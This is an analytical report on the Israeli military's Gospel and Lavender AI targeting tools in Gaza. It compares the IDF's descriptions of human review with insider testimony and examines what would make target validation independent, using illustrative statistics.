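# Did analysts check the targets? Israeli military accounts of the Gospel and Lavender, and the reporting that disputes them

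## The tools, the dispute and what independent validation means

The Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora) and Lavender are software tools that Israeli military intelligence has used in the Gaza Strip during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The Gospel suggests buildings and other structures for an analyst to examine as possible military targets. Lavender deals with people, but its function is disputed. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) calls it a database for comparing intelligence records, while Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists describe a system that marks suspected militants as potential bombing targets. Neither side claims that the software launches strikes by itself, but they disagree about how much people check its output before approving a strike.

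### What the software does

The IDF (2024) gives its fullest account of both tools in an article published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. According to the article, the Gospel was first used in operations in 2021, in an earlier round of fighting with Hamas. It combines data from separate datasets and points the analyst to objects that are more likely than others to be linked to an armed group. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott guesses how this might work. If the military holds many tagged, machine-readable reports about one militant (satellite images, phone data, notes from informants) and the same address appears repeatedly, software can detect the repetition and flag the address to an analyst. Elliott adds that in Gaza the address would very probably be the man's family home.

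Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on press reports, says that the Gospel's lists include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts told journalists that the military attacks power targets, which are civilian structures, to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

Human Rights Watch understands Lavender to give each resident of Gaza a number for how likely he or she is to belong to an armed group, with officers setting the threshold above which a person can become a target. Human Rights Watch believes the method is positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers start with people the military already suspects of membership, and the software finds traits they share in the surveillance data and searches the rest of the population for those traits. Human Rights Watch infers this from an Israeli officer's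 public talk about a tool that it takes to be Lavender or a closely related one. Elliott suggests a simpler method, in which people write down the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds everyone who fits. The IDF denies using any system to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

Two careful outsiders describe different mechanisms, which suggests how little anyone outside the military knows. In both descriptions, though, a name comes up because of a pattern in stored records, so anyone checking the name has to ask whether the pattern means what it seems to mean.

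### From nomination to strike

Three steps come before a strike, and public debate often conflates them. Nomination is putting forward a person or object as a possible target. Validation is checking that the person is a militant, or that the object has a military use, and that the law allows an attack. Approval is a commander's decision to strike.

According to the IDF, the software makes a suggestion, and a human analyst examines it and may then identify a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. Legal advisers and other specialists then give their views, and an operational commander decides. The staff must estimate the civilian harm from each strike and weigh it against the military advantage. Soldiers call the expected number of civilian deaths "naza", from the Hebrew *nezek agavi* (collateral damage).

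*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, describes much the same sequence for air strikes in general, with some complications. Some targets go into a bank, where they may wait for a long time. The military finds and hits others, called "dynamic" targets, in real time, which leaves less time to estimate civilian deaths. After a strike, analysts should find out whom it killed and feed the answer back into the software so that it doesn't repeat its mistakes.

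Validation checks whether a man is a fighter. Much of the later review considers whether, if he is, the military may bomb a particular house at a particular hour with a particular weapon. A legal adviser can do that second job conscientiously and still take the man's identity straight from the intelligence file. Later reviewers do sometimes catch errors of identity. A former military lawyer named Cox, replying to Elliott beneath the article, recalls working on thousands of target reviews and several times averting a mistake that would have killed civilians. But Cox also says that lawyers do not review every file, and that in a large war they cannot. The existence of later steps therefore doesn't show whether anyone rechecked the man's identity.

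### The dispute

The first report, Yuval Abraham's *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), appeared on 30 November 2023 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli news site, in partnership with its Hebrew-language sister publication Local Call. It drew on seven current and former Israeli intelligence officials and introduced the Gospel to most readers as a system that could "generate" targets almost automatically. In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, the NPR reporter Geoff Brumfiel (2023) counted more than 22,000 targets struck by 14 December, or over 300 a day, a pace that made the claim easy to believe. But that figure covers everything the military hit and does not show how many targets the Gospel first suggested.

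On 3 April 2024 the same two outlets published Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which made the system publicly known and rests on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The outlets had also shared the accounts with the Guardian, and the IDF sent that newspaper a written reply. The third round came in September 2026, when *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, premiered at the Venice Film Festival. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. The film has been free to watch on the Guardian's website since 7 December 2026.

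The seven, six and 24 witnesses should not be added up to 37, because some of the same people may well appear more than once. Abraham worked on all three works, and the directors say they had already published some of the film's testimony in the earlier investigations. The film adds detail and more voices, but it continues the reporting from 2023 and 2024 and cannot count as separate confirmation of it.

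The insiders say that in the first weeks of the war the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why a person had been named or examining the raw intelligence. They say human review could last seconds. Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, concludes more broadly that software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

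The IDF says both tools only help analysts find and compare intelligence the military already holds, and that an entry in either one can never by itself make someone or something a target. It says trained people identify targets and commanders approve strikes. In its 11 September 2026 reply to the film *NAZA*, the IDF spokesperson's office added that nobody can verify who the film's anonymous witnesses are or whether they were involved in what they describe.

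### What makes a check independent

Suppose both of these accounts are sincere. An analyst looks at a name, agrees with it and passes it on; an officer signs; a commander orders the strike. The IDF can truthfully say that human beings made every decision. The insiders can truthfully say that nobody found out whether the man was a militant. What separates the two statements is whether the check was independent, and a check is independent if it meets three conditions:

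1. It draws on evidence other than the evidence that produced the nomination.
2. The person checking forms their own judgement, and does not simply adopt the software's.
3. The person checking can reject the nomination, and in practice sometimes does.

An invented case shows why each of these is needed. The software suggests a man as a target because his phone number has exchanged forty calls with the phone of a known Hamas commander. An analyst opens the call record and counts forty calls. This confirms that the software read the record correctly, but it tells the analyst nothing new about the man. He may be a fighter, the commander's cousin, the commander's mechanic, or someone who bought a second-hand phone last month. More analysts checking the same record would count the same forty calls and still not know which he is.

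Suppose that the military also has an informant in the neighbourhood who knows nothing about the calls. If the informant says that the man trains with an armed unit, the case against him is much stronger, but if the informant says that he repairs cars, the analyst has a reason to stop. Sylvia likewise recommends that, in real targeting, another kind of intelligence should corroborate an identification unless the software is close to certain, and preferably even then.

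Some made-up numbers show how much more separate evidence can add than rereading the same record. Suppose 60 of every 100 men with such a call record are fighters. The figure stays at 60 however many people reread the record. Suppose also that an informant correctly names eight in ten fighters and wrongly names one in ten of the other men. Out of the 100, the informant will name 48 fighters and 4 other men, so about 92 per cent of the men named are fighters. Of the 48 men not named, 12 are fighters, or 25 per cent. This one check separates men who can fairly safely be identified as fighters from men whom nobody should bomb.

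The calculation works only if the informant's mistakes are unrelated to the phone record. If the informant calls the man a fighter because the man and the contact in that record are always drinking coffee together, both pieces of evidence reflect the same friendship, and the informant's report adds much less than it appears to. Independence is a matter of degree, and two files from different agencies can be less independent than they look.

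Separate evidence is not enough if the checker has already made up their mind. The informant's report might say only that the man is "often seen with" the commander. An analyst who reads it without seeing the man's score might think of a neighbour, but one who has just seen a high score will probably read it as confirmation. Human Rights Watch describes this tendency as automation bias, in which people trust a computer's output too much and may keep relying on it despite contrary information.

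The condition about rejection has two parts because analysts can have the power to reject targets and never use it. If an analyst approves all of a thousand names, either the software made no errors or the analyst was not catching them. Elliott cites the Israeli academic Tal Mimran, who says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send back targets that software has proposed. This counts in the IDF's favour, but without a figure it is hard to say how much. A lawyer may also return a file because too many civilians would die, which does not settle whether the man was correctly identified.

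The IDF, too, calls its analysts' examinations independent. Whether its use of the word meets these conditions depends on its exact wording and, much more, on what the analysts did.

"A human approved it" and "the target was independently validated" are therefore different claims, and the first can be true while the second is false. Elliott reaches a similar view. He argues that a person was in the loop in both accounts, and that the IDF may be describing how the process is meant to run and the insiders how it ran under pressure, when tools built to assist analysis turned into "a validation tool". Cox thinks this gives unnamed sources far too much credit, and that the facts fit just as well with a military that cares about the law and used technology to improve its targeting. This is a serious objection to Elliott's conclusion, but the two claims are different whether he or Cox is right about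 Gaza.

A failed check also does not prove that the target was wrong. If officers approved a list of names without examining it, most of the names might still have belonged to fighters, but the officers would have had no way of telling which did not.

### What evidence there is

The evidence on whether the checks were independent is all indirect. It consists of IDF statements, remarks Israeli officers made before the dispute, the testimony of insiders, an error rate some of those insiders reported, and casualty records together with a leaked intelligence database. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any outside body inspecting either tool. Human Rights Watch worked from public statements, press reports, interviews and some data the military apparently put online by mistake, and it could not document when or where the military used the tools. Sylvia wrote in 2024 that nobody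 could fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opened its systems.

Two years later it has not done so. Ben Kimon's *‘Blood libel’* (2026) reports that the inquiry the military's chief of staff ordered after *NAZA* concerns possible legal action against those involved and leaks of classified material. The Guardian says it compared its witnesses' accounts with leaked classified documents, which is probably the closest outsiders have come, but that tests the witnesses' accounts, not the software. The IDF has yet to say how often its officers overrode the tools' recommendations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026).

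## How the Israeli military describes the tools

The IDF has publicly described the Gospel and Lavender repeatedly since April 2024, usually in response to a newspaper or a film. It reuses much of the same wording but has denied different things on different occasions. Far more of its sentences concern what its rules require than what its officers did.

### The statements in order

According to The Washington Times (2024), the IDF first responded to +972 Magazine's report on Lavender on the evening of 3 April 2024, the day it was published. In its written reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that it uses no AI to identify militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on the military operatives of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may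 attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Four days later, UPI (2024) reported, the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani repeated most of this on social media and added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target that comes from intelligence.

The article of 18 June 2024 is much longer, and the IDF last updated it on 19 October 2026. In it the IDF rejects press claims that AI systems autonomously select targets and that the military uses them to strike unlawfully, calling both "completely false". Abraham's 2023 report did describe the Gospel as a system that could generate targets almost automatically. But in a passage about Lavender that UPI quotes, +972 Magazine wrote that the military treated the system's output "as if it were a human decision".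 The IDF can answer that accusation only by describing what its people did, and in the article it mostly describes procedure.

The IDF came closer to answering the accusation in a January 2025 reply to the New York Times. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that officers in some units considered a man a confirmed militant if Lavender simply listed him. By the IDF's count, three of the newspaper's more than one hundred interviewees had said so. The IDF (2025) replied that it was "currently unaware of such occurrences" and that they would breach its protocols. It added that the interviewees might not have known all the facts, or that a commander could later have stopped the strike. The reply also uses the phrase "merely tools", which appears in the current version of the June 2024 article. The IDF was therefore using the phrase well before the 2026 update.

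The spokesperson's reply to *NAZA* on 11 September 2026 has one sentence about AI, in which the IDF said that only human personnel make decisions on selecting and approving strikes. The IDF referred readers to the article for anything further.

The IDF followed with a longer rebuttal on 1 October, which runs to ten pages, according to Jüdische Allgemeine's *Was sagt das israelische Militär zum Film »NAZA«* (2026). The filmmakers had declined its request for a copy of the film, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), so the IDF relied on press coverage, the directors' own remarks and a representative who had attended a public screening. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes seven numbered points from the rebuttal, two of which concern the tools. One is that artificial intelligence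 "has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF", and the other is that Lavender is a database that assists analysts and does not contain approved targets. Most of the remaining points concern civilian deaths, including a denial that IDF directives ever fixed an automatic allowance of them per militant.

### Four different denials

The IDF makes four denials about the software across these texts. They are easy to confuse with one another, and only one text explicitly contains as many as three of them.

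| What the IDF denies | Reply to the Guardian, April 2024 | Article of June 2024, updated October 2026 | Reply to *NAZA*, 11 September 2026 | Seven points, 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the tools select targets by themselves | Implied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| That a tool's output can be the sole basis for a target | Not mentioned | Denied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| That Lavender is a list of people cleared for attack | Denied | Denied | Not mentioned | Denied |
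| That the IDF uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist | Denied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The denial that the tools select targets depends on the words "independently" and "autonomously". It would hold even if an officer approved every name Lavender put forward after a few seconds. i24NEWS quotes a broader version from the rebuttal, that AI "does not determine whether an object or a person is designated as a target". One could argue that software does determine the outcome if officers always accept its suggestions, even when an officer signs the approval. The IDF would presumably answer that the person who signs determines it. The denial does rule out targets passing automatically from computer to aircraft, but the insiders do not allege this.

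The rule that a tool's output cannot be the sole basis for a target implies that the analyst needs something more, but the IDF specifies what that is only for the Gospel. An analyst must thoroughly explore the suggestion and an authorised officer must approve it, though neither step has to add further evidence. For Lavender, the IDF says only that a person's inclusion cannot by itself identify him as someone the military may target. According to Fortune (2024), the intelligence officers in the April 2024 reporting said that they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that it belonged to a man. An officer who did this relied on two facts, the listing and the man's sex, so the listing was not literally the sole basis. On any sensible reading this breaches the rule's purpose, but the IDF has published no minimum standard for the check.

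The IDF's denial that Lavender is a list of people cleared for attack puzzled UPI. The agency reasoned that because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas's armed wing, a database of supposed members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The IDF's answer must depend on the word "confirmed", which it used in April 2024 and again in the article. On this reading, a person can appear in Lavender without anyone having established that he is a fighter. This is coherent, and it fits the insiders' complaint that officers treated unconfirmed people as confirmed, which would remove any protection the distinction offered. The two accounts are compatible because the IDF is describing the database's purpose and the insiders are describing how officers used it in the first weeks of the war.

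In the article the IDF also says that it regularly updates the database and verifies its data. This can be true even though the database includes unconfirmed people, because analysts can verify that a phone belongs to a certain man, and that he called a certain number, without verifying that he is a fighter.

Unlike the other three, the denial of prediction concerns what the software computes, so no rule about analysts could make it true. It is also the only one of the four that directly contradicts the insiders and Human Rights Watch. A score for how likely a man is to belong to an armed group is a prediction in the ordinary sense, so if Lavender produces such scores, the IDF's April 2024 statement was false.

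The IDF's denial could be true if read narrowly. Elliott suggests that people wrote down the attributes of a Hamas member and the software only returned everyone who matched. If so, the IDF might not call that artificial intelligence or a prediction, though the distinction would make no difference to the people on the resulting list. Human Rights Watch's main evidence against the denial is a 2023 talk by an officer of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, about a tool "for finding new terrorists".

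The IDF spokesperson's office refers readers to the article for more information, but the article doesn't repeat the denial about prediction. The IDF hasn't withdrawn that denial, and may think that "completely false" covers the subject. The article describes Lavender as slightly more than "simply a database". The IDF writes there that using it "complements existing processes for identifying terror operatives" and for distinguishing them from civilians.

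The IDF has also not denied using software to make estimates about buildings. It says the Gospel "suggests" that analysts focus their research on objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". This ranks buildings by likelihood, even if the program never displays a number. The IDF therefore acknowledges roughly the kind of software estimate for buildings that it denies for people. It describes the result as a starting point for research, which would be a sensible use if analysts then did the research.

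### What an independent examination involves

The first safeguard the article describes is a standard operating procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, the military's intelligence branch. According to the IDF, the procedure binds all intelligence officers and is part of the relevant personnel's training. It defines what the military may strike: objects that make an effective contribution to military action, members of an organised armed group, and people who take a direct part in hostilities. Only a trained and authorised analyst may identify a target. The IDF's separate targeting procedures then require the military to weigh civilian harm for each strike individually, not for a category of strikes.

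The IDF explains in a single sentence how an analyst examines the Gospel's suggestions. It says the analyst considers them and independently examines "their basis and validity", in light of the sources behind them and of additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant".

"Independently" here means independently of the software. The analyst reviews the intelligence that produced the suggestion and forms a view of it. He or she may also look at other intelligence, but only if it is relevant, and the IDF doesn't say who judges relevance or how. Of the conditions for an independent check, the wording includes the analyst's own judgement and implies a power to reject the suggestion, but it makes separate evidence optional.

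Going back to the sources is still a real check, because it catches the software's misreadings. For example, the software might flag a building because it has classed a van that appears outside every morning in satellite images as a militant group's. An analyst who opens the images may see at once that the van belongs to a bakery. The check does much less when the source itself is wrong, because an analyst who rereads a mistaken informant's report finds the same mistake.

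The IDF says that the tools use intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized", and that the tools do not generate intelligence an analyst could not otherwise reach. The IDF offers this as reassurance, and it partly is, because people have looked at the raw material before the software uses it. But the analyst who categorised an intercepted call as "contact with a Hamas commander" was judging the call, and nobody at that point need have judged whether the caller was a fighter. The software may usefully draw attention to a pattern that a person would have missed, but deciding what the pattern means is then left entirely to the examination afterwards.

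The article contains nothing about human targets as specific as the sentence on the Gospel. The closest statement is in the reply to the Guardian, where the IDF said that analysts verify that targets meet the legal definitions. To do this properly for a person, an analyst would have to establish that he belongs to an armed group or is participating directly in fighting. The IDF doesn't say what evidence analysts use to establish this, or how many sources. It has therefore told the public more about how analysts check buildings than about how they check men, though the accusations about Lavender concern men.

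The second approval is harder still to assess, because the IDF says that an authorised intelligence officer approves each identification but not what the officer looks at. An officer who reads the raw intelligence adds a substantial check, while one who reads only the analyst's summary can catch a gap in reasoning but will probably miss a factual error. The IDF's accounts also differ slightly on who identifies targets. In the article, the analyst identifies the target and the officer approves it, while in the rebuttal, as Ben Kimon quotes it, identification "is done only by authorized intelligence officers". This may be loose drafting, since the IDF also refers in the article to "intelligence officers who identify targets". But if one person could do both jobs in some units, those units would have one check instead of two.

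Commanders come last. Shoshani called their decision a separate process that requires "independent decision-making", and the article likewise separates the officers who identify targets from those who decide to strike them. The separation guards against one sort of failure, in which the people under pressure to find targets also order the attacks. Whether it guards against a mistaken identity depends on what commanders see. According to the IDF, "intelligence and other information regarding the target" goes to the professionals who advise them, and this would include the identification they are supposed to be testing. (An Israeli military official, speaking in September 2026 to i24NEWS, counted seven stages of targeting in all.)

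### Rules, practice and missing numbers

The IDF states most of these safeguards as rules. Analysts "must" conduct examinations, the procedure "requires" approval, and IDF regulations "do not permit" technology to identify targets in place of humans. These statements can be accurate even if officers do something else, but they have some value as evidence. If the rules are as the IDF describes them, an officer who approved names straight from Lavender was breaking them, and so was a commander who told him to. The insiders' account would then describe a violation rather than a written policy.

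Other IDF statements are about events. The claims that artificial intelligence "has never independently selected targets" and that analysts always make the identification cover every target in the war. The IDF offers no evidence for them beyond the rules themselves, and the word "independently" limits the claim about AI in the way already described. The IDF's January 2025 reply to the New York Times is more informative. In it, the IDF said it was "unaware" of officers treating a listing as confirmation, a careful statement about practice that is weaker than a denial. The IDF explained that it could not examine unidentified witnesses, which is fair. But it would not need their names to learn whether units had approved names from Lavender without checking them, because it could review its own approvals from those weeks. It has not said that it did.

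These texts are in the present tense, so they may not describe the procedure that applied in October and November 2023, the period of the insiders' most serious claims. In the article the IDF refers to "regulations in force" and says that it reviews and updates the Intelligence Directorate's procedure as needed. In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that its policy "did not change during the course of the war", but that statement is about the legal rule that members of armed groups are lawful targets, not how an analyst must establish membership.

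In its January 2025 reply, the IDF said that the attack of 7 October had "required an immediate adjustment" of its operational regulations, and that it kept adjusting them as the war went on. It attributed the first adjustments mainly to the fighting against thousands of militants inside Israel, where commanders were struggling to keep control of their forces. It also said that its regulations may move the authority to approve strikes between levels of command, and that some rules stayed the same. It didn't say whether the requirements for identifying a person had changed. An answer would bear directly on the insiders' account that the military gave permission in the first weeks to adopt Lavender's lists.

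None of the texts specifies how long an examination takes or should take. The only guidance is the word "thoroughly", which applies to the Gospel. The IDF has discussed shortage of time in other contexts. It conceded to the New York Times that in certain phases of the war officers could not use some measures for estimating civilian deaths, and argued that this broke no law. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, from September 2026, reports the IDF's acknowledgement that complex operations can produce more mistakes because people have less time to grasp the whole battlefield. The example was the June 2024 rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani, when a vehicle carrying hostages and soldiers got stuck. Checking a list of names is very different from a rescue under fire, but it would be odd if haste caused errors only in the rescue.

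The only figure on rejections is a rough one. According to defence sources in Ynet's *Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, the approval stages disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of disproportionate civilian harm or the possible presence of hostages. Neither reason concerns whether a man was a militant. The IDF has spoken of "tens of thousands of targeting missions", which would imply a rejection rate of something like one in a hundred, but the two figures may well cover different periods and count different things. A low rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because analysts might already have discarded bad targets before the approval stages, and the IDF has published no count of those.

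The IDF also claims that the tools make targeting more accurate. In the article, it says they reduce the risk of errors, and in a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, it said they had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". This may be true, since an analyst who can see every relevant record in one place should, other things being equal, make fewer mistakes than one who has to search for them by hand. But the IDF has not given accuracy figures from before and after it introduced the tools. It says in the rebuttal that assessments after strikes led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, and The American Israelite's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* (2026) reports that it acknowledged mistakes in complex combat operations. It has not said how many of those reviews concerned someone the military had wrongly identified as a militant.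 Sylvia, writing for RUSI, saw no indication of any process for correcting the model while the military was using it. The IDF says it regularly updates Lavender, which might refer to such a process but might equally mean adding new phone numbers.

The full text of the procedure could settle some of this. It might set a minimum number of sources for identifying a person, or a stricter standard when a name comes from software. In the article the IDF only summarises the procedure, and it has been unwilling to discuss its rules in detail elsewhere. Bellingcat's *Shot From Above* (2025) reports that when an investigative consortium asked about the IDF's rules for engaging drones and its definition of a terrorist, it was told that operational directives and regulations "are classified". A military has ordinary reasons for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew which patterns of behaviour led to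 an identification would avoid them. Those reasons apply much less to a rule about how many separate sources an analyst needs, or about whether the officer who approves a name has to open the file.

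## What Israeli officers said about target-finding software before the dispute

Since April 2024 the IDF has mostly described the tools in response to accusations, which gives it a reason to play the software down. Officers who spoke before +972 Magazine's first report, published on 30 November 2023, were promoting a technology to conference audiences, newspaper readers and, in one case, the readers of a book, and they wanted it to sound fast and powerful. The figures they gave are therefore weak evidence, but their remarks about how the software works deserve more trust, because an officer trying to impress an audience has little reason to invent a dull technical step.

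### The human bottleneck

In 2021 a book called *The Human-Machine Team* came out in English under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Abraham identified the author as the man who commanded Unit 8200 in April 2024. He argued for a machine that could process data fast enough to produce thousands of potential targets during a war. It would remove what he called a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them.

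The part about approval matters most because officers are supposed to reject bad nominations at that stage. Software can speed up approval without harm by showing an officer the satellite image, the intercepted call and the map together, so that a day's check takes an hour. Approval also goes faster if officers check less. The remark could refer to either, and it comes to us through Abraham, who is not a neutral source. It is also one man's opinion rather than a procedure. Still, it shows that two years before the war, a future commander of the unit saw slow human approval as a problem to solve.

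The military also had an institutional reason to want more targets. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, it created its Targeting Directorate to fix a shortage of targets by building up a bank of them before any conflict began. An organisation founded for that purpose will tend to measure itself by how many targets it produces, which is what its officers talked about.

### How many targets

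The best-known figure comes from a June 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's recently retired chief of staff. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, Kochavi said that "this machine" had generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza in the past, and that the military attacked half of them. He was describing the Targeting Directorate, which he called a unit of "hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities", so the figure reflects the work of people and software together. However, the defence news site DefenseMirror, in *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* (2023), presented his remarks as details of an AI-based targeting system.

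Other speakers gave much lower figures for the software. In February 2023 a colonel in Unit 8200, whom the press named only as Yoav, said that new digital methods had "helped produce 200 new target assets" in the ten days of the same operation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*. Brumfiel reports that Israel struck about 1,500 targets in that conflict and that about 200 came from the Gospel. If the directorate really produced 100 a day for ten days, the software may have contributed something like a fifth of them. (Kochavi said "once this machine was activated", so the directorate may not have kept up that rate throughout.)

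Claims about the improvement over older methods vary even more. In November 2022, Kochavi told a conference that the Intelligence Directorate now produced as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'*. A year later, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), which drew partly on a briefing at the target bank's headquarters, gave an even lower rate.

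| Source of the claim | Output with the new methods | Output before | Implied increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, November 2022 | A year's targets in a month | Not stated | 12 times |
| Colonel Yoav, February 2023 | 200 in ten days | Apparently the same number in "almost a year" | About 35 times |
| Kochavi, June 2023 | 100 a day | 50 a year, in Gaza | 730 times |
| The Jerusalem Post, November 2023 | About 100 every ten days | 10 every ten days | 10 times |

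Some of this spread probably comes from counting different things. The Jerusalem Post's figure is a routine rate for targets that the unit "finds and approves", while Kochavi's comes from a war and includes targets that the military never attacked. Kochavi didn't say why the military attacked only half of the targets he counted. The reason could be a failed check, a lack of aircraft or the ceasefire.

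The wartime figures are also inconsistent. In early November 2023, Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported that the directorate produced about 150 targets a day and had tripled a list that held several thousand when the war began. According to the headline, the military had identified more than 12,000 targets, but according to the article, it had struck them. If the list tripled to 12,000, it grew by 8,000 in under four weeks, or around 300 a day, twice the stated rate.

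Even a reliable daily rate would not show how carefully anyone checked the targets. If the directorate had 300 staff, 150 targets a day would allow two person-days for each target. Many of them presumably wrote software or did other work, but the pace alone does not prove that checks lasted seconds. It is also unclear whether the directorate's totals included men whom Lavender had listed.

A fast check is not always a bad one. Ynetnews describes a Hamas squad that a sensor detected preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops. The target bank turned additional intelligence resources on the squad, and a jet struck it. The whole process at the target bank took six minutes. The squad's preparations were visible at the time, and the military used a further source to check them. An analyst can't see anything like that when the target is a man asleep at home, so the case for bombing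 him rests on records about his past.

The Jerusalem Post reported that before 2019 the unit could research only top-tier targets in depth, and nobody would have followed up a vague report placing a low-level militant near a small "green and orange wall". With the new methods, the unit could pursue him as well. Militaries usually know a lot about commanders and little about junior fighters, so this change would add people about whom there was less evidence, just as the number of cases rose. The newspaper also described a check on banked targets to confirm that the military object was still there and no new civilians were nearby. That check is valuable, but it doesn't establish who a person is. It can also have applied to only a few of the wartime strikes, since, according to the same article, the unit generated and struck 90 per cent of its targets in real time.

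### The announcement of November 2023

The IDF made an announcement about the Gospel on 2 November 2023, four weeks into the war and four weeks before the first critical report. DefenseMirror quotes the IDF as saying that the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF said that the system uses artificial intelligence to give a researcher a recommendation, and that the goal is a "complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person".

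The IDF was already describing a person who makes the identification, so it did not invent the analyst's role later to answer its critics. In Brumfiel's account of the same post, a human analyst also decides whether to pass a recommendation on to the forces.

The goal of a complete match is harder to judge, because the IDF did not say that analysts identified targets without seeing the software's output. If they did, a high rate of agreement would show that the software was nearly as good as the analysts. But in the announcement, the software makes its recommendation to the analyst. Once the analyst has seen it, agreement may mean that both are right or that the analyst went along with it, and an officer who tracked matches would record an unexamined approval as a success. The IDF probably meant only that it wanted software as good as an expert.

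The IDF now describes the software differently. Its current article calls the Gospel a "technical tool" that suggests objects for research, does not describe it as artificial intelligence, and says that neither tool can "select or generate targets on their own". The two descriptions need not conflict, because officers may use "target" loosely for a candidate that nobody has approved yet. But the IDF readily said that the system produced targets when it was promoting the system's speed.

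### How software can find people

Yoav, the colonel who gave the figure of 200, commanded Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre. He was speaking at Tel Aviv University's AI Week, and the Israeli press covered the talk as a success story. The Guardian took it up on 11 April 2024, eight days after the Lavender report. The Jerusalem Post quotes his explanation of the method in a single sentence, which breaks down into five steps:

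1. "We take original subgroups." The software starts with people the military already believes to be militants, such as the members of a rocket squad. In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, Yoav calls the input "a list of previously incriminated people".
2. "Calculate their close circle." It gathers the people who have personal connections to that group.
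3. "Calculate relevant features." For each person it works out measurable facts. Yoav did not list any, but they might include how many of the squad he phones, where his own phone spends the night, and how often he changes handsets.
4. "Rank results and determine thresholds." It orders people by how closely they resemble the known militants, and somebody picks a cut-off. The names above the cut-off go forward.
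5. "Use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm." Officers report which results were good, and the developers adjust the software.

A stricter cut-off can make a list of suspected fighters more accurate but miss more of them, as in this invented example. Suppose ten known squad members have a close circle of 2,000 people, 100 of whom are also fighters. Of these, 70 fighters and 95 of the other 1,900 people are in touch with at least three of the ten. A list of everyone with that feature has 165 names, and only 42 per cent of them are fighters. Suppose the list is then limited to people whose phones go silent on the evenings when the squad trains, which is true of 56 of the 70 fighters and 19 of the 95 others. The stricter list has 75 names, and three-quarters of them are fighters, but it misses 44 of the 100 fighters.

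Whoever sets the cut-off chooses between missing fighters and listing people who are not fighters. Sylvia (2025) argues that even with very good software, a low cut-off could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate". The cut-off is chosen before any analyst sees a name, so even a careful analyst may not know how low it was.

The 19 men wrongly listed in the example would be fighters' brothers, flatmates, or friends who drive them to training and wait outside. The software lists them because their records look like a fighter's, so rereading those records would not clear them.

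The press reports of the talk differ on what the software was used to find. In Israel Defense's version, the software starts from a list of incriminated people and finds other dangerous ones. In Ynetnews's version, it finds leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". Picking out leaders among known militants is much safer, because a mistake concerns a man's rank and not whether he is a fighter. The "close circle" step suggests that the software also searched beyond the people already known, and Ynetnews may have simplified. But some of the 200 targets may have been men the military already had on file.

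The quoted steps don't include an officer confirming a man's identity before a strike, though the sentence does mention officers helping to improve the software. The omission is weak evidence that officers didn't check identities, since one sentence from a conference talk is unlikely to cover the whole process.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Testers can easily check most classifying software by running it on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. Human Rights Watch believes Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which software learns from a list of known members and a large population of unknowns. The usual test doesn't work for such software because the unknowns include both civilians and undiscovered fighters, and nobody knows which are which. If the tester counts everyone flagged from outside the list as an error, every fighter the software correctly discovers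 counts as a mistake.

The military can still test part of it. It can hide some known fighters from the software, run it, and see how many come out above the threshold. In the example, suppose that this test finds 56 per cent of them. The military also knows that the software put 75 names forward. To get the precision, the share of those 75 who really are fighters, it has to make this calculation:

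precision = (number of fighters in the circle × share of fighters found) ÷ names put forward

The share of names that are right depends on how many fighters are in the circle, which nobody knows. If there are 100, the software has found 56 of them, and 75 per cent of the names are right. If there are 50, it has found 28, and only 37 per cent are right. If there are 120, about 90 per cent are right. The software, the threshold and the test result are the same in all three cases, so a list can be mostly wrong even when the test result is good.

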